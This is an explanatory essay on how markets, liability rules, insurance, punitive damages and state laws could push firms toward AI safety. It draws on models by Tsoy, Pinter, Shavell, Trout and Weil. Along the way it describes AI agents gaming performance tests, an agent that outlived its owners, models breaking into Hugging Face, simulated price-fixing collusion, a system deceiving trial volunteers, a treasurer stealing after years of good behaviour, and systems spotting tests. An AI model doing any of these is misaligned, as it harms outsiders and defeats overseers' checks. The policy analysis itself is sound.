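Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, n is the effective amount of safety data, b is the size of the penalty for having too little data, and β is how quickly more data reduces accidents.

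An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can take bookings from its rivals. The rivals' loss is no concern of the agency's, so it spends more on safety than would maximize the profits of the industry as a whole. With m agencies whose services are substitutes to a degree γ between 0 and 1, a small saving in one agency's costs raises its own profit by

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

times as much as it raises the industry's. For five agencies with similar services (γ = 0.8), this is about 3.7. If doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents (β = 1), each chatbot gets about 1.9 times as much data as would be best for joint profits.

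More competitors do not always make chatbots safer, because they also reduce each agency's sales, so each agency has less to gain from a safer chatbot. With the same values, a chatbot gets about 20% less safety data when five agencies compete than when two do, unless the provider makes up the difference.

The provider's own incentives are weaker because it keeps only part of the benefit it creates after bargaining with the agencies. Suppose it charges subscription fees, has half the bargaining power, and collects general data whose benefit to the agencies grows with the square root of the amount collected. As long as the agencies are also adding their own data, the provider then collects a quarter as much as would be best for the industry. The agencies would gain by jointly paying it to collect more, but each bargains separately.

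Tsoy's results support the first two steps of the optimistic argument for the kind of accident that cost Air Canada C$812. They do not extend to catastrophes, which Tsoy explicitly excludes. Tsoy assumes that accidents are frequent enough for their rate to fall smoothly as training data increases, and that the firms using the AI system bear the cost of accidents. Tsoy also assumes that no firm gains enough from AI to drive its rivals out of business, but developers race because of the prospect of such a gain. Tsoy's main measure of welfare also omits the direct harm that accidents do to customers.

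### Prices as a restraint on AI agents

Pinter asks whether markets could restrain misaligned agents even if their owners cannot control them. In Pinter's model, each firm gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent can use it for productive work, such as writing software, or divert some of it to a task the owner did not authorize, such as passing performance tests without writing the software. The agent's objective depends on both the firm's profit and the agent's test score. The owner knows this but cannot dictate how the agent uses the capacity.

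Falling wages limit how much capacity agents divert. If agents everywhere divert more, less software gets written, so firms need fewer human engineers and the engineers' wages fall. Productive AI work then earns the firm more, because the engineers needed to complete it are cheaper. Since the agent cares partly about profit, it diverts less than it otherwise would.

Diversion also raises the chance of a common loss, a disaster that destroys part of the economy's output. For example, one agent's unauthorized activity might disrupt computer systems that many firms share. The disaster would reduce the firm's profit but not the agent's test score. The agent has less reason to do productive work when such a disaster is more likely.

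An agent that diverts an amount b stops where

m × (profit from one more unit of productive work) = ψ/(b₀ + b)

The left side is the profit the agent gives up, multiplied by m, the share of profit that firms expect to keep after allowing for a possible disaster. The right side is the agent's gain in test score from diverting one more unit. ψ is the weight the agent puts on the score, and b₀ affects how fast the gain shrinks as diversion grows. When other agents divert more, m falls, and the agent diverts more too.

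#### Two stable outcomes

The same economy can therefore settle into very different states. In Pinter's numerical example, agents divert about 3% of capacity in one equilibrium and about 87% in another. There is a third at about 35%, but small errors in what agents expect would move the economy away from it. The chance of a disaster, which the example assumes would destroy 99% of output, is about 14% in the low-diversion equilibrium and 99% in the high-diversion one. Pinter chose the example's values to show that several equilibria are possible, not to make a forecast. The model guarantees a single equilibrium if diversion raises the risk a little more than half as strongly as the example assumes.

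An agent with bad aims may also never act on them. If it cares only slightly about its test score and other agents behave, it will divert nothing. But over a certain range of ψ, the same agent would divert a great deal if it expected the others to. An owner who has watched an agent behave well for years could then see it change because of what other firms' agents were doing.

#### Too much investment, or too little

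Owners in the model may also buy too much AI capacity, because each takes wages and the risk of disaster as given. When they all expand, wages rise, which weakens the restraint on their agents. The agents then divert more, which makes a disaster more likely, and the higher risk encourages still more diversion. In Pinter's one-sector example, people would be best off with about 14% less capacity than the market builds.

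The result can reverse when there are two sectors. Suppose one makes software and the other makes devices that need it. If device makers buy more AI capacity and produce more devices, software becomes scarce and its price rises. The agents in software firms then do more productive work, and total diversion can fall. Device makers do not profit from this improvement at software firms, so they invest too little. In Pinter's example, a small charge on AI capacity in one sector raises overall human welfare, while a charge on capacity in the other sector lowers it.

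Safety spending can also achieve less than owners hope. In Pinter's model, owners can pay for verification, which reduces an agent's incentive to divert. When all firms verify more, wages rise and productive AI work becomes less profitable, which partly offsets that reduction. Shifting a little money from AI capacity to verification can still make people better off if firms do it together.

#### How far to trust the result

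Pinter asked leading language models for plausible values to get realistic magnitudes. Their central answers imply a single equilibrium with little diversion and little added danger from common risk, but their adverse scenarios imply much larger losses. These results are at most mildly reassuring, because nobody has measured how much AI agents value their test scores relative to profit. A language model's guess is a weak substitute for that measurement, especially when the question is how far to trust AI systems.

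The restraint also works only on agents that value the firm's profit. The debt-collection agent that outlived its owners pays its own bills, so no change in engineers' wages would give it a reason to stop. The model also assumes that a disaster would reduce profits proportionally more than the agent's test score. If both fell by the same proportion, expecting a disaster would no longer encourage diversion, but each agent would still endanger other firms.

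### What developers have done

The record of AI companies contains evidence for both sides. They spend money on safety without a court order. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and after its models broke into Hugging Face, it slowed its research and delayed a release. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 rejected price-fixing in simulations where an earlier version had colluded. But Microsoft laid off its AI ethics and society team while promoting its new models in 2023, and OpenAI let its tests continue after the first warnings in 2026.

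These examples show companies reacting to failures that became public or that testers could see. They are weak evidence of how much companies will spend to prevent dangers that have not yet appeared. Six months of safety work is also hard to judge without knowing how many people did it and whether they were preventing rude answers or studying deception.

Developers' own proposals are better evidence about racing. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that on November 30 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

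A company that expected to profit from being the only careful one would not need its rivals to agree. Developers A and B in the example both gain $76 billion from a binding agreement to test, but neither gains from testing alone. OpenAI may have other motives, since California had sued it two weeks earlier and a limit on everyone could also protect a leading company from competition. But the proposal fits the view that self-interest favors safety mainly when competitors face the same restriction.

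An agreement needs a measure that everyone can check. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a perplexity limit would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. A developer at the limit could keep racing without breaking the agreement, by using reinforcement learning to make its model better at hacking or planning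 but not at predicting text.

Kaplan's reply suggests that two leading rivals are willing to discuss limits, which we would not expect from the simple example of A and B. But they have not agreed on any, and developers who ignored a limit that others followed would gain the same advantage that A gets from skipping tests.

### Which failures self-interest covers

Commercial self-interest works best against frequent failures that hurt paying customers, such as wrong purchases, invented facts and bad booking advice, because customers can notice them and switch to another product. Trout finds that market forces supplement liability most for small risks and for accidents that harm a product's own buyers. Developers will probably keep reducing such failures whatever the law requires.

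Commercial self-interest is less effective against an AI treasurer that steals once, after years of good behavior. The owner would bear the loss and would gladly pay to prevent it, but she cannot tell which treasurers are honest when she buys one. Better tests would help even if the same parties still paid for accidents, because they would let a developer charge more for an honest system.

Better tests alone would not protect the flower wholesaler or the households on the grid. Even if the grid company knew exactly how likely its agent was to cause a national blackout, its owners would still compare the cost of prevention with the $100 million they could lose. The cement makers want their pricing agents to form a cartel, so an accurate test would help them find the agents that are best at colluding.

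The optimistic argument is therefore weakest for an AI system that behaves well with customers and testers until it can do great harm to everyone. Until then, selling it is profitable, and its developer may believe it is safe. Commercial pressure would prevent such a catastrophe only if the work companies do to please customers also happened to remove the system's hidden aims, and nobody yet knows how often it does.

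## Liability rules and insurance that make firms bear outside harm

The grid company with $100 million in assets does no testing, because most of the harm that testing would prevent falls on other people. Lawmakers can try to change this by making the company hold more money, buy insurance, share the cost of damage with its rivals, or pay in advance for the risk it creates.

### What a premium does

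Suppose the 2% risk of a $1 billion blackout is annual, and a law makes the company insure the full $1 billion. The insurer can see how much testing the company does, and it charges exactly what it expects to pay out. With no testing, the premium is $20 million a year. Spending $3.5 million on testing halves the premium to $10 million, and spending another $3.5 million halves it again to $5 million. A third round would cost more than the $2.5 million it saves, so the company stops at two, which is the efficient amount.

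The company now pays every year for a blackout that happens on average once in 200 years. It will give the agent control of the switches only if that is worth at least $12 million a year to the company, up from $2 million without insurance. The $12 million consists of $7 million for testing and $5 million for the premium.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of a person who has $100,000 and a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person expects to pay $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of coverage, the premium is $5,000. Cutting the risk to 0.9% would save the person $100 without insurance, but it lowers the premium by $500.

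Compulsory insurance makes a firm more careful only if the insurer can see how careful the firm is. Take the richer grid company, which has $500 million and spends $3.5 million on testing when it is uninsured. Suppose it must buy full coverage from an insurer that cannot tell good testing from bad. Testing no longer lowers its premium, and the insurer pays for any blackout, so the company stops testing and the chance of a blackout rises from 1% to 2%. The insurer expects this and charges $20 million. The high premium still discourages the company from using the agent for trivial gains, but the insurance requirement has made the agent more dangerous.

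Partial coverage can also weaken care. In another of Shavell's examples, a person with $200,000 who might cause $1 million of harm buys $500,000 of coverage for $30,000. An accident would bankrupt this person with or without the policy, but after paying the premium, they have only $170,000 left to lose.

The alternative is to require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets. This does not make firms that meet the requirement less careful, and it keeps out the poorest firms, which would take the least care. It also keeps out some firms that should operate. If a start-up with $50 million in assets has an agent worth $30 million a year, the agent is worth running even if the start-up does no testing and the agent causes $20 million of harm a year on average. Shavell shows that the best asset requirement is therefore always lower than the possible harm. The best insurance requirement does better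 than the best asset requirement when insurers can observe how much care firms take, but either may be better when they cannot.

Shavell adds that such requirements tend to be undesirable when the people at risk are the firm's own customers, who can take the danger into account when they buy. The case for the requirements is strongest when the people at risk are outsiders, like the flower wholesaler.

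Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, and Mackenzie Arnold argued in comments published by the Institute for Law & AI that insurance probably will not work without liability law. An insurer charges for the claims it expects to pay. If it expects courts to reject most households' claims after a blackout, as New York's highest court rejected Julius Strauss's, the premium will be small however much harm a blackout would do.

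### Insurers are retreating

Few insurers now want to cover AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from upcoming policies. State regulators had approved over 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers by April. A standard clause excluding generative AI from general liability policies took effect on January 1, and in July the organization that drafted it confirmed it was working on exclusions for AI agents.

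Insurers don't have to use an exclusion once it is approved. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to use its own. Many older policies still cover AI because nobody thought to exclude it, which insurers call "silent coverage". This may be the worst arrangement for encouraging firms to take care, since the insurer pays for accidents but doesn't charge more to customers who run dangerous agents.

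Specialist insurers sell AI coverage but cap it at $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in coverage. Insurers normally rely on accidents happening separately, so that premiums from customers who have no accidents pay the claims of those who do. But a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims on the same day.

### How the nuclear industry shares the bill

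American insurers were similarly unwilling to cover nuclear power in the 1950s. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which pays for an accident in layers. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current amounts:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurance for the plant where the accident happens | $500 million |
| Second | All 95 participating reactors, up to $158.0 million each | $15.0 billion |
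| Surcharge | The same reactors, up to 5% more | About $0.75 billion |
| Above about $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress finds the money | No fixed amount |

Reactor owners pay for the second layer only after an accident, and at most $24.7 million per reactor a year. Collecting the full amount would take almost seven years. The industry owes nothing above the cap. The law commits Congress to consider further compensation but names no source of funds, so victims bear the remaining losses until Congress acts. They cannot claim on their home insurance either, because American property policies exclude nuclear accidents.

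No accident has yet reached the second layer. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident. The Congressional Research Service cites more than $90 billion in public damages from Fukushima, and it calculates that liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be limited to $47.8 billion.

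If one reactor causes $10 billion of harm, insurance pays the first $500 million. Under the second layer, the owners of all 95 reactors split the remaining $9.5 billion, paying $100 million per reactor. The careless owner pays no more than the others, which gives it little extra reason to be careful, though it may also lose its plant. The owners of the other 94 reactors have a strong reason to watch it.

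Trout describes how American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the first layer of coverage, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts premiums to what it finds. The inspections let the insurer observe how much care a plant takes, as Shavell's argument requires. The average premium was about $1.5 million per site in 2025, or 0.3% of the coverage. But government inspectors also oversee American reactors, so we can't tell from the industry's record how much of its safety comes from insurance.

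Critics call the cap a subsidy because the industry does not pay for the worst accidents it could cause. Supporters reply that victims get money sooner and more reliably than they would by suing a bankrupt utility.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed a similar scheme for advanced AI. Developers would have to insure against events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. They would be liable up to a limit, even if they had been careful. Because nobody else would be liable, victims would not have to work out whether to sue the user, the website or the developer.

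CSIS doubts that the nuclear scheme can be copied closely. Reactors are few and in known places, and one agency regulates them all. A faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses in different industries. Someone would have to decide whether these losses counted as one accident or thousands, and how much of each loss the business should have prevented. CSIS still favors preparing a federal backstop for losses too large for private insurers.

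### A mandate for a few developers

Trout (2025) argues that a poor insurance law would require many AI companies to carry perhaps $100 million of coverage for a wide range of harms. Insurers would exclude catastrophes if the law let them, and the largest developers would buy their policies from subsidiaries they own, called captives. A captive pays claims with its parent's money and has little reason to challenge its parent's safety decisions.

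Trout recommends a law that would require insurance from only the few most advanced developers, and only for named catastrophes such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Each developer would need about $2 billion or more in coverage. The insurer would have to be financially strong and could not be a captive owned by the developer alone.

After talking with insurers, Trout expects some to offer a few hundred million dollars of coverage for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, which is 20 to 33 times the nuclear rate. The market would probably fail for coverage much above $500 million. Trout therefore wants governments to encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If the developers refused, regulators could force existing insurers to provide the coverage together.

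Suppose five developers form a mutual insurer and share its claims equally. If one of them causes a $2 billion disaster, each pays $400 million. The careless developer bears only a fifth of the insured loss, so it has less incentive to take care than if it had to pay the whole $2 billion. But the other four have a reason to inspect its work, because they share the loss, and their engineers understand the technology well enough to do so. The mutual could also pay for safety research that no developer wants to fund alone.

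The arrangement also has weaknesses. The members compete and may not want rivals' engineers to see their unreleased models. They may all misjudge the same danger. Because their money comes from one industry, a disaster that frightened customers away from AI would leave every member poorer just when the mutual had to pay.

Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, could gain from such a mandate. The article discloses the connection and says the company did not pay for the research.

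A $2 billion insurance policy adds nothing to what the owners of an $800 billion company can lose, so the proposal has to work in other ways. One is inspection, and another is the premium, which is a yearly bill for a danger that managers would otherwise ignore.

#### The record of cyber insurance

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) are skeptical of this approach, based on evidence from cyber insurance, which pays for hacking losses and has existed since the late 1990s. According to CSIS's summary, they found that insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage, set shallow security requirements and enforced them unevenly. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance the criminals. Schwarcz and Wolff recommend that regulators require companies to report AI incidents in a standard form rather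 than wait for insurers to gather the data.

Trout replies that insurers who cannot price a company's risk precisely can still refuse to cover the company until it adopts a particular safeguard, as cyber insurers have done with multi-factor login. Even a crude premium based on company size would discourage developers from releasing systems too widely. Government agencies would find the dangers just as hard to assess as insurers do.

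Trout also points out that cyber insurers have priced their risks fairly well overall. In 2017, when the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, they still paid out only 32.4% of premiums in claims. But accurate pricing doesn't answer Schwarcz and Wolff's complaint that cyber insurers did too little to prevent attacks. An insurer can predict attacks accurately and charge enough to cover them without preventing any.

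#### Making rivals pay the remainder

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Benjamin Gil Friedman, 2025) proposes making the industry a backup payer. As *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes the principle, if a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer that caused it, the other developers pay the remaining damages.

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion causes $200 billion of harm and loses everything. If its four rivals must split the remainder equally, each owes $37.5 billion. Victims are fully compensated, and the rivals have a strong reason to stop a reckless competitor beforehand. But without rights to inspect or sanction one another, they would carry a risk they could not control. The reckless developer's owners still lose only $50 billion, and if the harm exceeds what the whole industry owns, outsiders again bear the excess.

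Trout and colleagues also consider catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a trust and earn high interest, but lose some or all of the money if a specified disaster happens. Victims don't have to worry that the money will be gone, because it is already in the trust. Holding the money in advance makes the bonds expensive, and they provide only about 0.5% of coverage in the cyber insurance market.

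### Punitive damages for a lucky escape

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil starts from the problem that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters after which nobody could pay compensation. Weil proposes making firms pay for those disasters in advance, when the same kind of failure causes a smaller accident. The victims of the smaller accident would receive punitive damages on top of compensation for their own losses.

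For example, an AI system runs a trial of a risky drug and cannot find enough volunteers. Instead of telling anyone, it deceives people into taking part, and some fall ill. The developer was lucky, in a sense, that the system revealed its bad aims in a drug trial and not somewhere worse. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for what each victim should receive:

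S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

- S is the victim's punitive damages.
- N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, judged by what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the system.
- C_P is the victim's ordinary compensation, and C_T is the total compensable harm the developer should have expected.
- E_P measures how closely the victim's injury is tied to the larger danger. If precautions that halve the risk of this injury also halve the risk of disaster, E_P is 1. If they cut the risk of disaster by only 10%, it is 0.2.
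- E_A is the average of that measure over all the compensable harm.

Suppose releasing the system carries a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that does $1,000 trillion of harm, so the expected harm from the disaster, N, is $1 billion. The expected compensable harm is $50 million. Half of that comes from deceiving patients, with an E of 0.6, and half from ordinary dosing mistakes, with an E of 0.2, so the average E is 0.4. A deceived patient with $1 million of injuries accounts for 1/50 of the expected compensable harm and receives $1 billion × 1/50 × 0.6/0.4, or $30 million, on top of ordinary compensation. A patient with the same injuries from a dosing mistake receives an extra $10 million. If 25 patients of each kind sue, the developer pays the full $1 billion plus $50 million in ordinary compensation.

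The last part of the formula addresses an obvious way to cheat: a developer could train its system to avoid small, visible accidents while leaving the larger danger in place. Weil concedes this in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and says it is why the formula should give so much weight to the link between small accidents and the larger danger. But the formula applies only when somebody has been hurt, so a developer that removed every small accident and none of the larger danger would pay nothing.

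#### Proof, courts and money

N and the E terms are very hard to estimate. Weil suggests testing whether a system could cause particular disasters and how likely it would be to try. Juries would then choose a figure with experts' help. If one expert puts the chance of disaster at one in a million and another at one in 10,000, the punitive damages in the drug trial would be $1 billion using the first figure and $100 billion using the second. A system that can tell when it is being tested would make both estimates less reliable.

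American courts would also have to change their practice, because they normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards far above a single-digit multiple of ordinary compensation would be constitutional, and the deceived patient's award is 30 times ordinary compensation.

Victims must still prove that the system injured them, and somebody has to sue. In AISI's test, agents acted against outsiders but caused no real-world harm, so there were no ordinary damages to multiply. Hugging Face did suffer a break-in but has not sued OpenAI.

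The judgment-proof problem also returns. Suppose the drug trial had only a one-in-ten chance of causing the $50 million of injuries. C_T is then $5 million, and the punitive damages if the injuries happen rise to $10 billion, because one award has to make up for nine occasions when the developer paid nothing. Rarer warnings require larger awards, which are more likely to exceed what the developer can pay. Weil acknowledges in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability has trouble with disasters that give no warning at all. Weil also doubts that courts could hold a developer responsible for starting a race that made its rivals careless.

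According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil would combine punitive damages with compulsory insurance, requiring more coverage for models with more dangerous abilities. But insurers are more reluctant to cover a company that may owe enormous punitive damages. Trout and colleagues note that limiting or barring such damages would make AI easier to insure, and that scholars disagree about whether doing so would leave people better off.

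### Fines in three states

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that liability addresses the core problem directly, while some other scholars see lawsuits mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. California, New York and Illinois have since adopted laws that apply before anyone is hurt, requiring large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents.

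California's threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a comparison by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Illinois closely follows the California and New York definitions, according to the law firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
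|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| **Maximum fine, first violation** | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| **Maximum fine, later violations** | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| **Independent safety audits** | Not required | Not required | Required from 2028 |

A $1 million fine is 0.1% of $1 billion in damage. It is also less than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, since New York and California count only companies with revenue above $500 million as large. New York first set its maximum fines at $10 million and $30 million, but a 2026 amendment cut them to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

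It is fairer to compare these fines with what a developer could gain by breaking the rules than with $1 billion, because they are not fines for causing a disaster. New York's, for instance, punish a developer for failing to report or making false statements, and several violations can bring several fines. If an honest incident report would cost a developer a $50 million contract, a $1 million fine gives it little reason to report, even if the fine is certain.

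Victims cannot sue under New York's RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. If a developer followed its published plan and still caused $1 billion of harm, it could owe no fine, and the victims would have to rely on ordinary liability law.

These laws may help most by producing information that courts and insurers can use. A court can compare a developer's published safety plan with what the developer did, which is useful while AI has no settled standard of care. An insurer could use an independent audit to learn how carefully a developer tests its models and set the premium accordingly. Both benefits require auditors who check more than the paperwork and companies that look for their own failures, but Arlen's work shows why a company may prefer not to find failures it would have to report.

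### Charging for harm nobody could collect

The threat of damages after the event cannot deter a disaster that would leave nobody able to sue or pay, so the firm has to be charged beforehand. An insurance premium does this only in part, because the insurer charges only for what it might have to pay. If a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster, a fair annual premium for a $2 billion policy is $20 million, whether the disaster would cost $2 billion or $5 trillion. The insurer has no reason to charge anything for the risk of human extinction, because it would pay no claims afterward.

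A government could use a corrective tax to charge a developer for the whole expected harm without promising to compensate anyone. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all 8 billion people, and the government values each life at $10 million. The tax would be $80 billion a year, which few developers could pay for long. If the chance were one in 100 million, the tax would be $800 million a year, which a developer could pay and keep operating.

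The tax would encourage care only if it fell when the developer made its system safer. Otherwise the developer, like the grid company with the blind insurer, would pay a large bill that testing could not reduce. The government would therefore need to measure the danger of each system before release, which nobody can yet do reliably. With such a measure, the government could also forbid release until the danger was lower.
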